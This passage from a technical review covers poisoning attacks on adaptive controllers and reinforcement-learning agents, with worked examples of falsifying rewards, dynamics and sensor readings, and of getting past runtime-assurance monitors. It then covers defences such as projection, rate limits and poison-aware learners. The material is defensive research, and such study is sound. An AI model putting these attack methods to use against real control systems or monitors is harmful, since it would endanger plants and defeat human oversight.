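It can also fail when the unwanted action earns a lot immediately. Suppose the designer of the heating controller had rewarded heater output, so that the high setting earned 1 in a cold room as well. A controller that always used the high setting would earn 1 at every step, however the room behaved. No policy can earn more than that here, so no change to the room could make the low setting better.

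Sabotaging the high setting alone can't produce a margin larger than 0.67, because the low setting would earn only that much on average even if the high setting almost never warmed the room. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that an attack on the dynamics exists if, for each action that needs to be made worse, the target action has a large enough advantage in immediate reward or in the states that follow it. This condition is sufficient but not necessary.

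An adversary who can change both rewards and dynamics avoids these failures and can choose the method that takes less effort for each action. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the same work, measures effort by giving each kind of change a weight. Lowering a reward by 1 lowers the action's value by 1. Moving probability from a good state to the worst one lowers the action's value by the amount moved times the difference in value between the two states. The paper's experiments weight reward changes three times as heavily as probability changes. With those weights, the effort in the heated room is about 1.1 for sabotaging the high setting and 3.5 for lowering its reward.

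### Planning on altered data and learning in an altered environment

An agent that plans offline receives a complete model of its environment, or data from which to build one, and computes its policy once. The adversary only alters the model beforehand, so its best choice is the smallest change that works, even if that change affects the target actions.

An agent that learns online receives a reward and a new state after every action, and the adversary has to alter this feedback for as long as the agent runs. The size of an attack is now the sum of its alterations over time. Over 10,000 steps in the heated room, the attack that changes all rewards by 0.35 adds up to 3,500. For online attacks, Rakhsha and colleagues therefore add the attackability test's constraint that rewards for the target actions stay unchanged, and they extend it to transitions.

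As in that test, the learner's regret then limits how often the adversary has to act. In the altered room, each use of the high setting costs the controller ε divided by the share of time that a controller on the high setting would spend in the cold room. With the sabotaged heater that share is 0.43, so each use adds 0.1/0.43, or 0.23, to the regret. The general bound is

expected steps off target ≤ (m/ε) × (expected regret + 2V)

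where m is the largest such share for any state and action, and V is the largest absolute value of any state, measured relative to the target policy's average reward. The term 2V allows for the agent starting in a good state or ending in a bad one.

If the controller's regret in the altered room is 100 after 10,000 steps, it has used the high setting at most about 440 times. The adversary has interfered in less than 5% of the steps, at a total cost of about 480. A better learner takes less interference to steer, because it needs fewer trials to reject the action that the adversary has spoiled.

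### What the simulations found

Rakhsha and colleagues tested the attacks on a chain of four states with two actions, "left" and "right". Each action worked as intended with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent moved to a random state. The agent earned 0.5 in the two middle states and −0.5 in the last, while the reward in the first varied between −5 and 5. The target policy was always to go right.

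Reward attacks worked for every margin tested, from 0 to 1, although larger margins required larger changes. Attacks on the dynamics alone became impossible above a margin of 0.85. In the extended version, which used a discount factor of 0.99, the limit was 0.75. Attacks on rewards and dynamics together could require much smaller changes than attacks on either one alone.

In the online tests, the reward in the first state was −2.5 and the margin was 0.1. The agent used UCRL, an algorithm with guaranteed low regret, and results were averaged over 20 runs. When the adversary left the target actions untouched, the agent learned the target policy, and the share of wrong actions and the average cost kept falling. When the adversary instead used the attack with the lowest cost against an offline agent, the total cost grew in proportion to time.

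The extended version repeated the test with a Q-learning agent that took a random action in one step out of a thousand. The share of wrong actions and the cost fell at first and then levelled off, because the agent kept taking random actions. The pattern was the same in a navigation task with nine states.

Planning the attack took little computing time. For a chain of 100 states, the extended version reports 1.3 seconds for a joint attack that does not change the target actions and 273 seconds for one that may change them. Such a chain is still tiny compared with a plant that has continuous temperatures or pressures, and Rakhsha and colleagues leave such plants to later work.

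### What a physical adversary would need

In the model, the adversary changes the probabilities of the next state directly. In a real room, it would need something like a motorised window that responds to the controller's choices. If an open window always stops the room from warming up, the adversary has to open it in about two thirds of the steps in which the controller uses the high setting. It also has to detect the setting early enough to act within the same ten-minute step.

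Leaving the window slightly open all the time would not work. If that halved the chance of warming for both settings, to 0.4 and 0.2, the average rewards would be 0.67 and 0.5, and the high setting would still be better. The adversary must know the room well enough to predict such effects, and its window must be large enough to produce them.

A sensor on the window would expose this attack, but extra thermometers would not. A simple heat balance might also reveal it, since it is physically odd for a room to lose heat mainly when the heater works hardest. Other systems offer an adversary more natural opportunities. Rakhsha and colleagues mention stock management, where supply and demand determine how the state changes, so a large customer could influence the dynamics just by placing orders.

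An adversary might also act through another controller that shares the environment, such as the heating system of the flat next door. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies this kind of attack, which may be more practical than changing the environment directly. However, the adversary is limited to effects that the other controller's actions can produce, so some target policies are impossible to teach, and determining which ones is computationally hard.

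The controller's estimate can stay wrong long after the interference stops. Suppose the heating controller estimates the chance of warming from all its past uses of the high setting, and has used it 440 times in the sabotaged room. It would then need about 150 uses in the normal room before the estimate rose above the low setting's 0.4. If the controller now tries the high setting only occasionally, those 150 uses would take a long time.

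### Attacking without knowing the dynamics

An adversary who does not know the transition probabilities can learn what it needs during the attack. In the maze attack of Li and colleagues from December 2024, the adversary sits between the environment and the agent and falsifies the recorded states and rewards. It knows which states can follow each action but not how likely they are. With some probability, it replaces the recorded next state with one drawn at random from the possible ones. After each batch of data, it adjusts this probability and the false rewards so that the target actions gain a chosen lead in Q-value while the alterations stay small.

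In the maze, a Q-learning agent would normally have moved right from its starting square. The adversary wanted it to move down, along a route with penalties. The agent learned to do so, and averaged over five runs, the Q-value of moving down exceeded that of the next-best action by the target margin of 1.0. The test made the attack easier by supplying a sample for every combination of state and action in every round. A real controller visits some states rarely, which would slow both the agent's learning and the adversary's. Li and colleagues do not prove that the method converges.

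Random replacement also limits what the adversary can do to the dynamics. In the heated room, the adversary could lower the high setting's apparent success rate from 0.8 to 0.5 but no further, because half of the random replacements would be "warm". It could raise the low setting's rate from 0.4 to 0.5. At most, this would make the two settings look equally good, and the adversary would have to alter rewards to put the low one ahead.

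### Random false environments and learned world models

If the adversary always alters the environment in the same way, a learner that knows about the attack may be able to work backwards from the false environment to the true one. Lu, Lai and Xu (2025), in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, prevent this by choosing the false environment at random. Suppose that half of all rooms warm up with probability 0.8 on the high setting and the other half, which are draughty, with probability 0.26. Before training starts, the adversary tosses a coin to decide which kind of room the learner will experience throughout, whichever kind the room really is, so training gives the learner no information about the real room.

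The controller will choose the wrong setting half the time when it later runs in the unaltered room. A wrong choice loses at least 0.1 per step, so the expected loss is at least 0.05 per step. Lu and colleagues prove that, in general, the loss is at least the probability of misidentifying the environment times the smallest loss from using a wrong policy. This bound holds for every learning method, even if the learner knows exactly how the adversary chooses. The adversary needs more equipment than a window, because it must also be able to make a draughty room seem well insulated. It also can't choose which policy the learner adopts, because the attack only aims to keep the learner from identifying its environment.

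An adversary can also attack the dynamics through a controller's learned world model. This is a neural network that predicts the next state, and the controller uses it to simulate plans before acting. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studies models that developers train on a large data set and later update with data from the deployed robot. The adversary looks for a false model that is close to the true one but leads to bad plans, then alters some of the new records so that ordinary training moves the network towards the false model.

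The tests used simulated robots and altered at most 10% of 5,000 new records. The attack reduced the average return for a running dog from 637 to 478. Poisoning in random directions reduced it only to 607, while replacing the whole model with the false one reduced it to 270. The attack had little effect on a running cheetah, whose average return fell from 838 to 806. The altered records were almost as close to the original model's predictions as clean ones, and the detection methods in the study mostly missed them.

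Hu and colleagues tried only to lower performance. They point out that even when an adversary has a target policy, there may be no false model that makes that policy the best choice and is also close enough to the truth to escape notice.

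## Limiting how far and how fast a controller may adapt

An operator who cannot stop an adversary from altering data can still limit its effect on the controller. Bounded adaptation means any rule that limits how far or how fast a controller may change its parameters, or what evidence it may change them on. Engineers introduced several of these rules in the 1980s to prevent drift and bursting. None of them requires detecting an attack, but some work better than others when an adversary chooses the disturbance.

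The scalar regulator with the altered database, x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t), where u(t) = −â·x(t), is simple enough to use for comparing them. Its loop multiplies the deviation x by a − â at each step, so it stays stable as long as the estimate â differs from a by less than 1.

### Keeping the estimate in an interval

Projection resets an estimate to the nearest permitted value whenever an update would take it outside a fixed set. Suppose the set is an interval that contains a and extends ρ either side of its centre. The error in the estimate is then at most 2ρ, so no step can multiply the deviation by more than 2ρ. The loop is therefore stable whenever ρ is below 1/2, whatever the adversary does to the stored data and even if the estimate jumps at every step.

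With a noise variance of 1, as before, the worst cases under projection are:

| Half-width ρ | Largest loop factor | Largest long-run variance | How far a can leave the interval with the loop still stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.04 | Less than 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.33 | Less than 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.78 | Less than 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | Grows without limit | Not at all |

The adversary can still make regret grow in proportion to time, but the interval limits the slope.

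This argument relies on accurate live readings. Suppose a is 0.9, the interval runs from 0.5 to 1.3, and the adversary holds the estimate at 1.3 and inflates every live reading by half. The controller then applies −1.95·x, so the loop factor is −1.05 and the loop is unstable. A false offset of fixed size does less harm, because it adds only a bounded push at each step.

### Ignoring small errors

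A dead zone switches adaptation off whenever the error is small enough to have been caused by a disturbance. Sanei and French apply this rule in *Projections or Dead-Zones* to a controller whose gain k can only rise. With a dead zone of size η, the gain rises at the rate (|y| − η)·|y| while the magnitude of the output, |y|, exceeds η, and otherwise stays constant. If no disturbance exceeds η, every signal stays bounded and the output ends up within η of zero.

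In the earlier example of drift under a constant disturbance of 0.1, a dead zone with η = 0.1 stops the gain from growing beyond about a + 1, because the output has then fallen to 0.1. But if an adversary supplies a disturbance of 3, the gain grows to a + 30 before it stops, which may destabilise a plant with unmodelled lags. The designer therefore has to know how large the disturbance can be, but an adversary has no reason to stay below that limit.

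A dead zone also has a drawback when nobody attacks, because the output may stay anywhere within η of zero even after the disturbance has gone. In a self-tuning regulator, the dead zone can also preserve a false estimate. If â is wrong by 0.5, the prediction error is half the deviation, so with η = 0.1 the regulator learns nothing from deviations smaller than 0.2. An adversary could introduce the false estimate during a large disturbance, and it could persist after the attack ends.

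Sanei and French compare the dead zone with projection, which in their controller means freezing the gain once it reaches a fixed maximum. They judge each design by the worst-case sum of the peak values of the state, the input and the input's rate of change. The dead zone does better if the designer knows the size of the disturbance but has to set the maximum gain very high to be safe. A high maximum gives little protection because a small constant disturbance can slowly raise the gain to a large value, and a sudden reversal of the disturbance then produces a violent change in the input.

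### Pulling the parameters back

Leakage, also known as σ-modification, continually pulls the parameters towards zero or some other nominal value. In *Input and Output Performance of M-MRAC in the Presence of Bounded Disturbances*, Stepanyan and Krishnakumar apply it to model-reference adaptive control by subtracting σ times each gain from that gain's rate of change. They prove that all signals stay bounded under any bounded disturbance, even if the designer does not know its size, but the bounds they prove grow with the disturbance.

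The scalar regulator makes the weakness easy to see. Let each update move the estimate a fraction g of the way to the value that the latest record implies, and a fraction σ of the way to a nominal value a₀. If the adversary shifts every record by c,

â(t+1) = â(t) + g·(a + c − â(t)) + σ·(a₀ − â(t))

and the estimate settles at

(g·(a + c) + σ·a₀) / (g + σ)

If the nominal value happens to be correct, the remaining error is c·g/(g + σ), so leakage reduces the bias but doesn't cap it. When g and σ are equal, leakage halves the bias, and the adversary can restore it by doubling c. c then has to reach 2 instead of 1 to make the loop unstable.

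Leakage, which pulls an estimate towards a nominal value, causes an error if that value is wrong, even when no one has tampered with the data. For example, if the correct value is 0.9 and each update moves the estimate by equal fractions towards the data and towards a nominal value of zero, the estimate settles at 0.45.

Leakage can also cause bursting. While the plant is quiet, the controller has little to learn from, but the leakage continues. The gains shrink until they no longer stabilise an unstable plant, deviations grow, and the controller has to learn again. In a 200-second simulation with σ = 0.03, Stepanyan and Krishnakumar's conventional controller produced such bursts, and adapting a hundred times faster made them smaller but did not end them. The bursts disappeared when they also fed the tracking error back into the reference model. Another variant, e-modification, makes the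 leakage proportional to the tracking error, so it fades when control is accurate.

### What projection alone guarantees

A plant with several state variables is harder to protect, because an adversary may be able to cause instability by alternating between stable controllers. Suppose that under one controller the state (x₁, x₂) becomes (0.5x₁ + 2x₂, 0.5x₂) at the next step, and under another it becomes (0.5x₁, 2x₁ + 0.5x₂). Deviations die out under either controller alone, but grow about 4.5-fold every two steps if the controllers alternate at every step.

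*Classical Pole Placement Adaptive Control Revisited* (Miller, 2017) proves a strong guarantee for an adaptive controller that uses projection but no dead zone, leakage or excitation. The proof assumes that the plant is linear and of known order, and that its true parameters lie in a known set that is bounded and convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). It also assumes that the controller can influence every part of every plant in the set.

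After each measurement, Miller's estimator moves to the nearest parameters that fit the newest record exactly and then projects them onto the permitted set. Because the set is convex, projection never moves the estimate further from the true parameters.

One of Miller's examples shows why the exact fit matters. The true plant is y(t+1) = 2·y(t) + u(t), and both coefficients are permitted to range from 1 to 2. The controller starts with estimates of 1 for the coefficient of y and 2 for the coefficient of u, so it applies u = −0.5·y, which multiplies the deviation by 1.5 at each step. After one step, the exact fit gives 2.2 and 1.4, and projection reduces the 2.2 to 2. The controller then applies about −1.43·y, which multiplies the deviation by about 0.57 at each step. These estimates and multipliers are the same whatever the size of the initial deviation.

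Most designs add a constant to a denominator in the update to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. The constant makes the controller learn very slowly from small signals, so a tiny deviation in this example can grow to a huge multiple of its starting size before the controller reacts.

For the exact version, Miller proves that

size of the state at step k ≤ c·λ^k·(initial size) + Σ c·λ^(k−1−j)·(|r(j)| + |d(j)|)

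Here d is the disturbance, r is a weighted sum of recent commands, c is a constant and λ is a number below 1. The sum runs over the steps j before k. The influence of each disturbance therefore fades geometrically. If there is no command and no initial deviation, halving every disturbance halves the bound. The controllers of the early 1980s did not have this guarantee.

The theorem holds for every bounded disturbance, including one that an adversary designs with full knowledge of the plant. It also covers additive errors in the measured output, because these can be rewritten as disturbances of the same form. The estimator needs only the last few readings, so an adversary has no database of old records to edit.

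However, the theorem guarantees a bounded state but not an accurate estimate. Miller notes that a disturbance can ruin a good estimate if it is large compared with the plant's signals. When the plant is nearly still, even a tiny disturbance can therefore move the estimate a long way within the permitted set. A large command can then produce a large error, as in the bursts that Tsakalis constructed. The theorem allows for this because its bound includes the command. It also gives no value for c, which may be too large for a particular plant.

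The guarantee still holds when the plant changes slowly and occasionally jumps, as long as the true parameters stay in the set, and it also holds with some unmodelled dynamics. *Classical d-Step-Ahead Adaptive Control Revisited* (Miller and Shahab, 2019) extends it to controllers that aim for a chosen output several steps ahead, and *Model Reference Adaptive Control with Linear-like Closed-loop Behavior* (2021) extends it to discrete-time model-reference adaptive control.

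Requiring a single convex set is too restrictive when the designer does not know whether an input raises or lowers the output. A convex set that covers both cases must also contain a plant on which the input has no effect. *A Convolution Bound Implies Tolerance to Time-variations and Unmodelled Dynamics* (2019) describes a controller for parameters that may lie in either of two sets. The controller runs one estimator for each set and switches between the estimators.

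Falsified readings that scale with the state, like the inflated readings above, need a different design. Jin, Haddad and Yucelen (2017), in *An Adaptive Control Architecture for Mitigating Sensor and Actuator Attacks*, consider an adversary who multiplies all the state readings by the same unknown factor and adds an unknown mixture of known functions to the commands. Their controller uses a known model of the plant and estimates the attack, with projection keeping the estimates within limits. They prove that the state stays within a bound that grows with those limits and with how fast the attack changes. Their attack model does not cover an adversary who falsifies only one sensor.

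### Limiting each change

Limiting each update to at most r delays the adversary. Starting from a correct estimate, the adversary needs at least 1/r updates to create an error of 1 and make the scalar loop unstable. With r = 0.005 and one update a minute, that takes at least 200 minutes. The loop still becomes unstable eventually unless someone intervenes before then.

The correlation between successive live readings can provide the warning, because 100 readings are enough to measure a shift to within about 0.1. If the adversary moves as fast as the limit allows, the shift averages 0.75 over the second hundred updates, far more than chance could explain. A patient adversary could instead stop at a shift of 0.1, which is hard to detect but does little harm in this example.

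The same limit also slows adaptation to real changes in the plant, and recovery from an attack is just as slow. If the plant parameter a suddenly jumps from 0.9 to 2.1, the regulator needs 40 updates to bring its error back down to 1, and by then the deviation has grown about 47-fold.

Miller's algorithm has an optional limit of this kind, which skips an update when the prediction error is larger than any plant in the permitted set could produce without a disturbance. This caps each update at slightly more than twice the distance from zero to the farthest point of the set. The limit rejects absurd data but hardly slows an adversary.

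A tighter limit is more useful in combination with projection. Miller's proof relies on a result by the control theorist Kreisselmeier that if a system is stable with each of its settings held fixed, with deviations dying out at some common rate, it remains stable when the settings change slowly enough. For this result to apply, projection has to ensure that each permitted controller is stable on the real plant, and the rate limit has to be small enough. An adversary then cannot use the alternating trick, even if it chooses every estimate. Kokotovic and colleagues showed that without such projection, even slow adaptation can drift into instability.

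### Returning to a fixed controller

Engineers can also limit the consequences of adaptation without restricting adaptation itself. In runtime assurance, a monitor tracks the plant's state and switches control to a simple, verified fallback controller when the state gets too close to unsafe conditions. The safety guarantee depends only on the monitor and the fallback, so engineers don't have to verify the learning controller.

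The monitor has to act before the plant reaches the edge of the safe region. Suppose a plant follows x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t) and is safe while x stays between −8 and 8. If the fallback can apply an input of at most 1 in either direction, it can hold the state at 5. From 6, which is still in the safe region, the state rises to 6.2 even with the fallback's full input, and it keeps growing until it passes 8. If the learning controller can apply at most 0.5 in the wrong direction, the monitor must take over once the state passes 3.75, because one more step under the learning controller could then carry it past 5.

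The fallback needs more control authority than the learning controller and usually performs less well. It also doesn't protect against a target policy that keeps the plant inside the trigger region. For example, the sluggish gain of 0.6 on the heated tank might never cause a switch. After a switch, the operator should restore an earlier set of parameters before letting the learning controller resume, because the learning controller still has the false ones.

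### When the monitor's own readings are false

Runtime assurance usually assumes that the monitor receives the true state or an estimate with random errors. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) examines when the switch to the backup controller still works if an adversary controls some of the monitor's measurement channels and can report anything on them.

Suppose three thermometers measure the same tank and an adversary controls one. If they read 2, 2 and 9 degrees, the monitor can identify 9 as the false reading. With only two thermometers, reading 2 and 9, it cannot tell which is false. In general, an adversary who controls q channels can produce readings with two possible explanations, each involving a different group of q compromised channels. The monitor can rule one out only if the channels left after removing any 2q still determine the state, a property called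 2q-sparse observability.

Al-Eryani proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a monitor that leaves the learning controller in charge until the state has left the trigger region. The theorem assumes a linear plant, no measurement noise and an immediate switch. The necessity result also assumes that the learning controller can drive the plant into the states the adversary hides. If the condition fails, a monitor can always stay safe by switching too readily, so the adversary forces a choice between safety and keeping the learning controller in use.

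A simulation of a mobile phone network with six cells compared two monitors. The eight sensor channels met the condition for one corrupted channel, but the adversary controlled two. The safe limit on each cell's load deviation was 1. The first monitor used the adversary's preferred explanation of the readings and never switched, and the deviation reached 52.9. The second, more cautious monitor checked every state consistent with the readings and switched if any lay outside the trigger region. It switched at step 13 and kept the peak deviation at 0.58.

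Even with the cautious monitor, the adversary can force a switch to the fallback whenever it likes by driving the state to the trigger, so the fallback must be good enough to run for long periods. This monitor remains safe when noise is bounded, but it reliably leaves the learning controller in charge only if sensor error is small enough compared with the gap between normal operation and the trigger.

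Al-Eryani finds two ways to tolerate more corrupted channels. The monitor needs only the part of the state that determines safety, so defining safety by the network's total load instead of the load in each cell raised the number of corrupted channels it could tolerate from one to three. Trusted sensors helped even more. With three counters that the adversary could not influence, the monitor worked even if all six other channels were corrupted.

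The attack also requires an accurate model of the plant. When the adversary's model was wrong by 1%, the false readings became detectable in 92% of 400 trials. The theorem does not cover an adversary who changes the plant's dynamics, as in environment poisoning.

### Choosing the permitted set

The designer must choose the permitted set for projection before the attack begins, when they may know little about the plant, but physical knowledge can often supply one. In the heated tank, an extra kilowatt for one minute delivers 60 kilojoules, enough to warm about 29 litres of water by half a degree. If the tank always holds between 20 and 40 litres, the warming per kilowatt, b, must lie between about 0.36 and 0.72. With a fixed at 0.9, the regulator's gain then stays between about 1.3 and 2.5, and every gain in that range keeps the tank's temperature stable at every permitted volume. If the designer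 has no such knowledge and the set is wide, they have to rely on Miller's theorem, which applies only if the estimator learns from the same readings that the controller uses.

Real plants can also change unexpectedly. If a leaves its interval by a distance m, the error can reach 2ρ + m, and the loop is certain to stay stable only while this is below 1. A narrower interval therefore tolerates larger unexpected changes. An estimate that stays at the edge of the interval is also a useful alarm, because either the plant has changed or someone is altering the data. Engineers should then measure the plant independently before they move the interval. If the interval automatically recentres on the latest estimate, an adversary can move it step by step, and it then limits only how fast the estimate can change.

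Projection does not prevent an adversary from slowly steering the estimate within the permitted set, and the adversary can hold it at any value there for years. However, the set limits the harm, and the limit falls quickly as the set shrinks. In the scalar example, the extra loss per step is at most 4ρ²/(1 − 4ρ²), so reducing ρ from 0.25 to 0.1 lowers this bound from 0.33 to 0.04. A smaller set also leaves the controller less able to follow genuine changes, and at ρ = 0 it no longer adapts.

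The designer also has to find every policy in the set acceptable, which requires more than stability. In the tank example, the worst permitted combination multiplies each deviation by −0.9, so the temperature swings from one side of its target to the other, and the swings take 22 minutes to shrink tenfold. This behavior is stable, but many operators would reject it. The backdoored cars of Burbano and colleagues also had stable controllers. Checking a whole set takes more work than checking one controller, but engineers can do it in advance, without guessing which policy an adversary will want.

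Limiting a controller's parameters is practical when there are only a few and they have a physical meaning. A neural network may have thousands of weights, and two networks with similar weights may still behave differently. For such a controller, a fallback and limits on its actions are easier to justify than limits on its parameters.

### Guidance and law for working plants

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published joint advice on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor or control physical processes. The advice, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), is mainly about machine learning and language models, but the agencies say it may also apply to traditional statistical modelling. Classical self-tuning regulators are therefore at the edge of its scope.

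The agencies advise owners to protect operating data from deliberate and accidental poisoning, include poisoning in their threat models, and watch for signs of manipulation. They treat model drift as a separate risk, in which a model becomes less accurate because it receives data that its original training did not represent, as can happen when production changes. They advise owners to set safe operating bounds that reveal drift and to keep updating models with new operating data. An adversary can use those updates to manipulate the model, so the agencies' advice to validate models in simulation before deployment is especially important.

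They also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to trigger human intervention. How well this works depends on how fast the controller adapts. The 200 updates in the rate-limit example take more than three hours at one a minute, but only a fifth of a second at a thousand a second.

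Finally, the agencies want every AI-enabled process to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, with set thresholds for switching. This is close to runtime assurance, and Al-Eryani's result applies to it, so the thresholds may not work if they depend on readings that an adversary can falsify.

The agencies' example for local controllers is a lightweight, pre-trained model that detects anomalies, balances loads or maintains a known safe state. An adversary cannot steer such a model while it runs, although poisoned data could still affect it at the next retraining. The agencies also expect more devices with built-in AI that can modify control. These illustrations do not establish how common online learning is in industrial control. Most of the attacks on learning controllers described so far took place in simulation, so they do not show how often such attacks happen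 in working plants.

European law requires developers of high-risk AI systems that keep learning after they enter service to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Developers must also take measures against any such feedback loops, which are part of normal operation for a learning plant controller. The same article allows backup or fail-safe plans to achieve robustness. It also requires resilience against unauthorised attempts to alter a system's behaviour, and the law firm Lewis Silkin notes that data and model poisoning are among the vulnerabilities the article lists.

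These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* treats machinery, which includes many controlled plants, as a special case.

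## A learner that assumes its rewards were altered

Bounded adaptation limits the harm that false data can do, but the controller still treats the data as true. A reward learner can instead account for tampering. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, designed an agent that sees only altered rewards and infers what the true rewards could have been. The agent knows how the plant responds to its actions and assumes that the adversary made the smallest change to the rewards that puts the target policy ahead of every other policy by some margin, as in the attacks of Rakhsha and colleagues. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared alterations.

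### Two pump speeds

Suppose a controller decides every minute whether to run a pump slowly, for a reward of 10, or fast, for a reward of 4. An adversary wants the pump to run fast and requires the fast reward to appear higher by 1, so it must shift the difference between the rewards by 7. Splitting this shift evenly minimizes the sum of the squared changes, so the adversary lowers the slow reward to 6.5 and raises the fast one to 7.5. A naive agent then runs the pump fast and earns the true reward of 4.

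The defended agent sees 6.5 and 7.5 and notices that they differ by exactly the adversary's margin. If the adversary moved each reward by some amount α, the true rewards are 6.5 + α for slow and 7.5 − α for fast. The agent cannot tell whether α is 0, 3.5 or 100. If it runs the pump slowly with probability p, its true average reward is

6.5p + 7.5(1 − p) + α(2p − 1)

When p is below one half, a large enough α makes this average arbitrarily low. When p is one half or more, the average is lowest at α = 0, where it equals 7.5 − p. The worst-case average is therefore highest at p = 1/2. The agent then tosses a coin every minute and earns 7 on average, whatever α is. That is 3 more than the naive agent earns and 3 less than it could earn by always running the pump slowly.

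Running it slowly all the time would have been better here, but would earn only 6.5 if nobody had altered the rewards, which the agent cannot rule out.

### The general problem

With several states, the agent looks for the policy π that solves

maximise over π the minimum over R of score(π, R), where the smallest attack on R gives R̂

R̂ stands for the rewards the agent sees, and R stands for a candidate set of true rewards. The score is the average reward per step, with later steps discounted. The target policy is the best policy under R̂, so the agent can identify it.

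An adversary who makes the smallest change pushes a rival policy down to the margin and no further. As before, it is enough to consider the target's neighbours, which differ from it in one state. A neighbour that trails by more than the margin ε therefore tells the agent nothing about the alterations, and only those that trail by exactly ε are suspicious. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the candidates for the true rewards are exactly

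R = R̂ + Σ α·(visits of the neighbour − visits of the target policy)

The sum runs over the suspicious neighbours, each with its own α of zero or more. "Visits" means the discounted share of time a policy spends on each combination of state and action. For the pump, the slow policy has visits (1, 0) and the fast one (0, 1), so the rewards are again 6.5 + α and 7.5 − α.

The agent then picks the policy with the highest score under R̂, but considers only policies whose own visits overlap with those of each suspicious neighbour at least as much as with those of the target. For such policies, every α can only raise the true score. This gives the guarantee

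true score of the defended policy ≥ its score under the altered rewards

The agent can calculate the right-hand side, which gives a lower bound on its true performance. The calculation is a linear program that took 1.8 seconds to solve on a laptop for a chain of 100 states.

The 2021 paper also compares the defended agent with the best policy, which the guarantee does not do. For plants where actions do not affect later states, it proves that the defended agent falls short of the best policy by about half as much as the naive agent does, plus a term proportional to ε. It constructs a case in which no defence can reduce the shortfall to appreciably less than half the naive agent's. Where actions do affect later states and the defended policy's visits do not meet a further condition, the defended agent can do worse than the naive one by an arbitrarily large amount under some true rewards consistent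 with the assumed attack.

### Knowing the margin or only a bound on it

An agent given the adversary's margin, ε, looks for neighbours exactly ε behind the target policy. If it has only an upper limit on ε, it finds the smallest gap between the target policy and any neighbour, and uses that gap as ε if it is within the limit. When there was an attack and the limit is at least ε, the smallest gap equals ε, so the agent chooses the same policy as it would if given ε.

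If the limit is too high, the agent can lose reward unnecessarily. For example, if the pump's true rewards are 6.5 and 7.5 and nobody has altered them, an agent with a limit of 2 still tosses its coin and loses half a unit per minute. If the limit is below the adversary's margin, the agent treats the altered rewards as genuine and adopts the target policy.

An adversary who knows the limit can exploit it. Against a limit of 2, it can set a margin of 2.1 and report 5.95 for slow and 8.05 for fast. Each reward then moves by 4.05 instead of 3.5, and the defended agent runs the pump fast. Zhang describes adversarial learning as a game in which the learner commits first and the adversary replies. In that order, any fixed limit fails if the adversary is able to exceed it.

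### Experiments with a fixed attack

Banihashem and colleagues tested the defence on the four-state chain that Rakhsha and colleagues used, with a margin of 0.1 and a limit of 0.2. The best policy scored 0.34, the target policy −0.42 and the defended policy 0.03, so the defence recovered about 60% of the score lost to the attack. In a nine-state navigation task and an 18-state grid, the defended policy scored well above the target policy whenever the limit was at least as large as the margin.

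They also added random errors to the rewards, before or after the attack. The defended agent still beat the naive one on average, but errors after the attack did more harm, because the suspicious neighbours' gaps were no longer exactly equal and the agent missed some of them. Suspecting every neighbour whose gap was within 0.1 of the smallest, instead of within 0.0001, helped when there were errors. Without errors it could lower the score, because the agent also suspected neighbours that the adversary had never touched.

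All of these tests gave the agent an exact model of a small environment.

### An adversary who does not behave as modelled

The defence works only because the adversary's thrift leaves a pattern in the rewards. In the journal version of the paper, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023) examined how much the agent needs to know about what the adversary is trying to keep small:

| What the agent knows about the adversary's cost | Minimum for the true score? | Finding the best defence |
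|---|---|---|
| It is based on the sum of squared alterations | Yes | Easy |
| It is the sum of the sizes of the alterations | Yes | Easy |
| It belongs to a family that includes both of these | Yes | NP-hard |
| It is the largest single alteration | Not for some altered rewards | NP-hard |
| Nothing | No | Not applicable |

For the family in the third row, a simple policy gives a guarantee, though not the best one. The agent finds the target policy and never takes any of that policy's actions. In the pump example, the agent would always run the pump slowly and be sure of at least 6.5.

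The fourth row matters because planned attacks often keep the largest single alteration small. Such an adversary can change other rewards by up to the same amount without making the largest alteration any bigger, so the altered rewards carry less information. Suppose the pump had four speeds, and the three that the adversary does not want all looked equally good. Any one of those three could have an enormous true reward while all the other speeds are disastrous. To be safe in each case, the agent would have to choose each of the three at least half of the time, which is impossible.

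An adversary can also deliberately mislead the defence. For example, the pump might have a third option, standing still, which earns 0. The adversary reports 6.5 for slow and 7.5 for fast as before, but also reports 7 for standing still. An agent with a limit of 1 sees a smallest gap of 0.5, suspects that standing still was the best option before the attack, and divides its time between standing still and running fast. It earns 2, although it calculates a guarantee of 7.25, while the naive agent earns 4. The theorem does not cover this adversary, because it alters the rewards more than it needs to: the decoy requires an alteration of 7, twice as large as the others.

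### When both sides adapt

In *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023) let the defender learn which margin to assume. The game lasts T rounds, and the environment sets new true rewards in each round. The adversary picks a margin from a finite list while the defender picks the margin it will assume, and neither sees the other's choice. The defender receives the altered rewards, computes a policy with the method above and then learns that policy's true score. The adversary sees the policy, the assumed margin and the probabilities with which the defender chose it. It can alter the rewards without limit and improves its choices with a no-regret algorithm.

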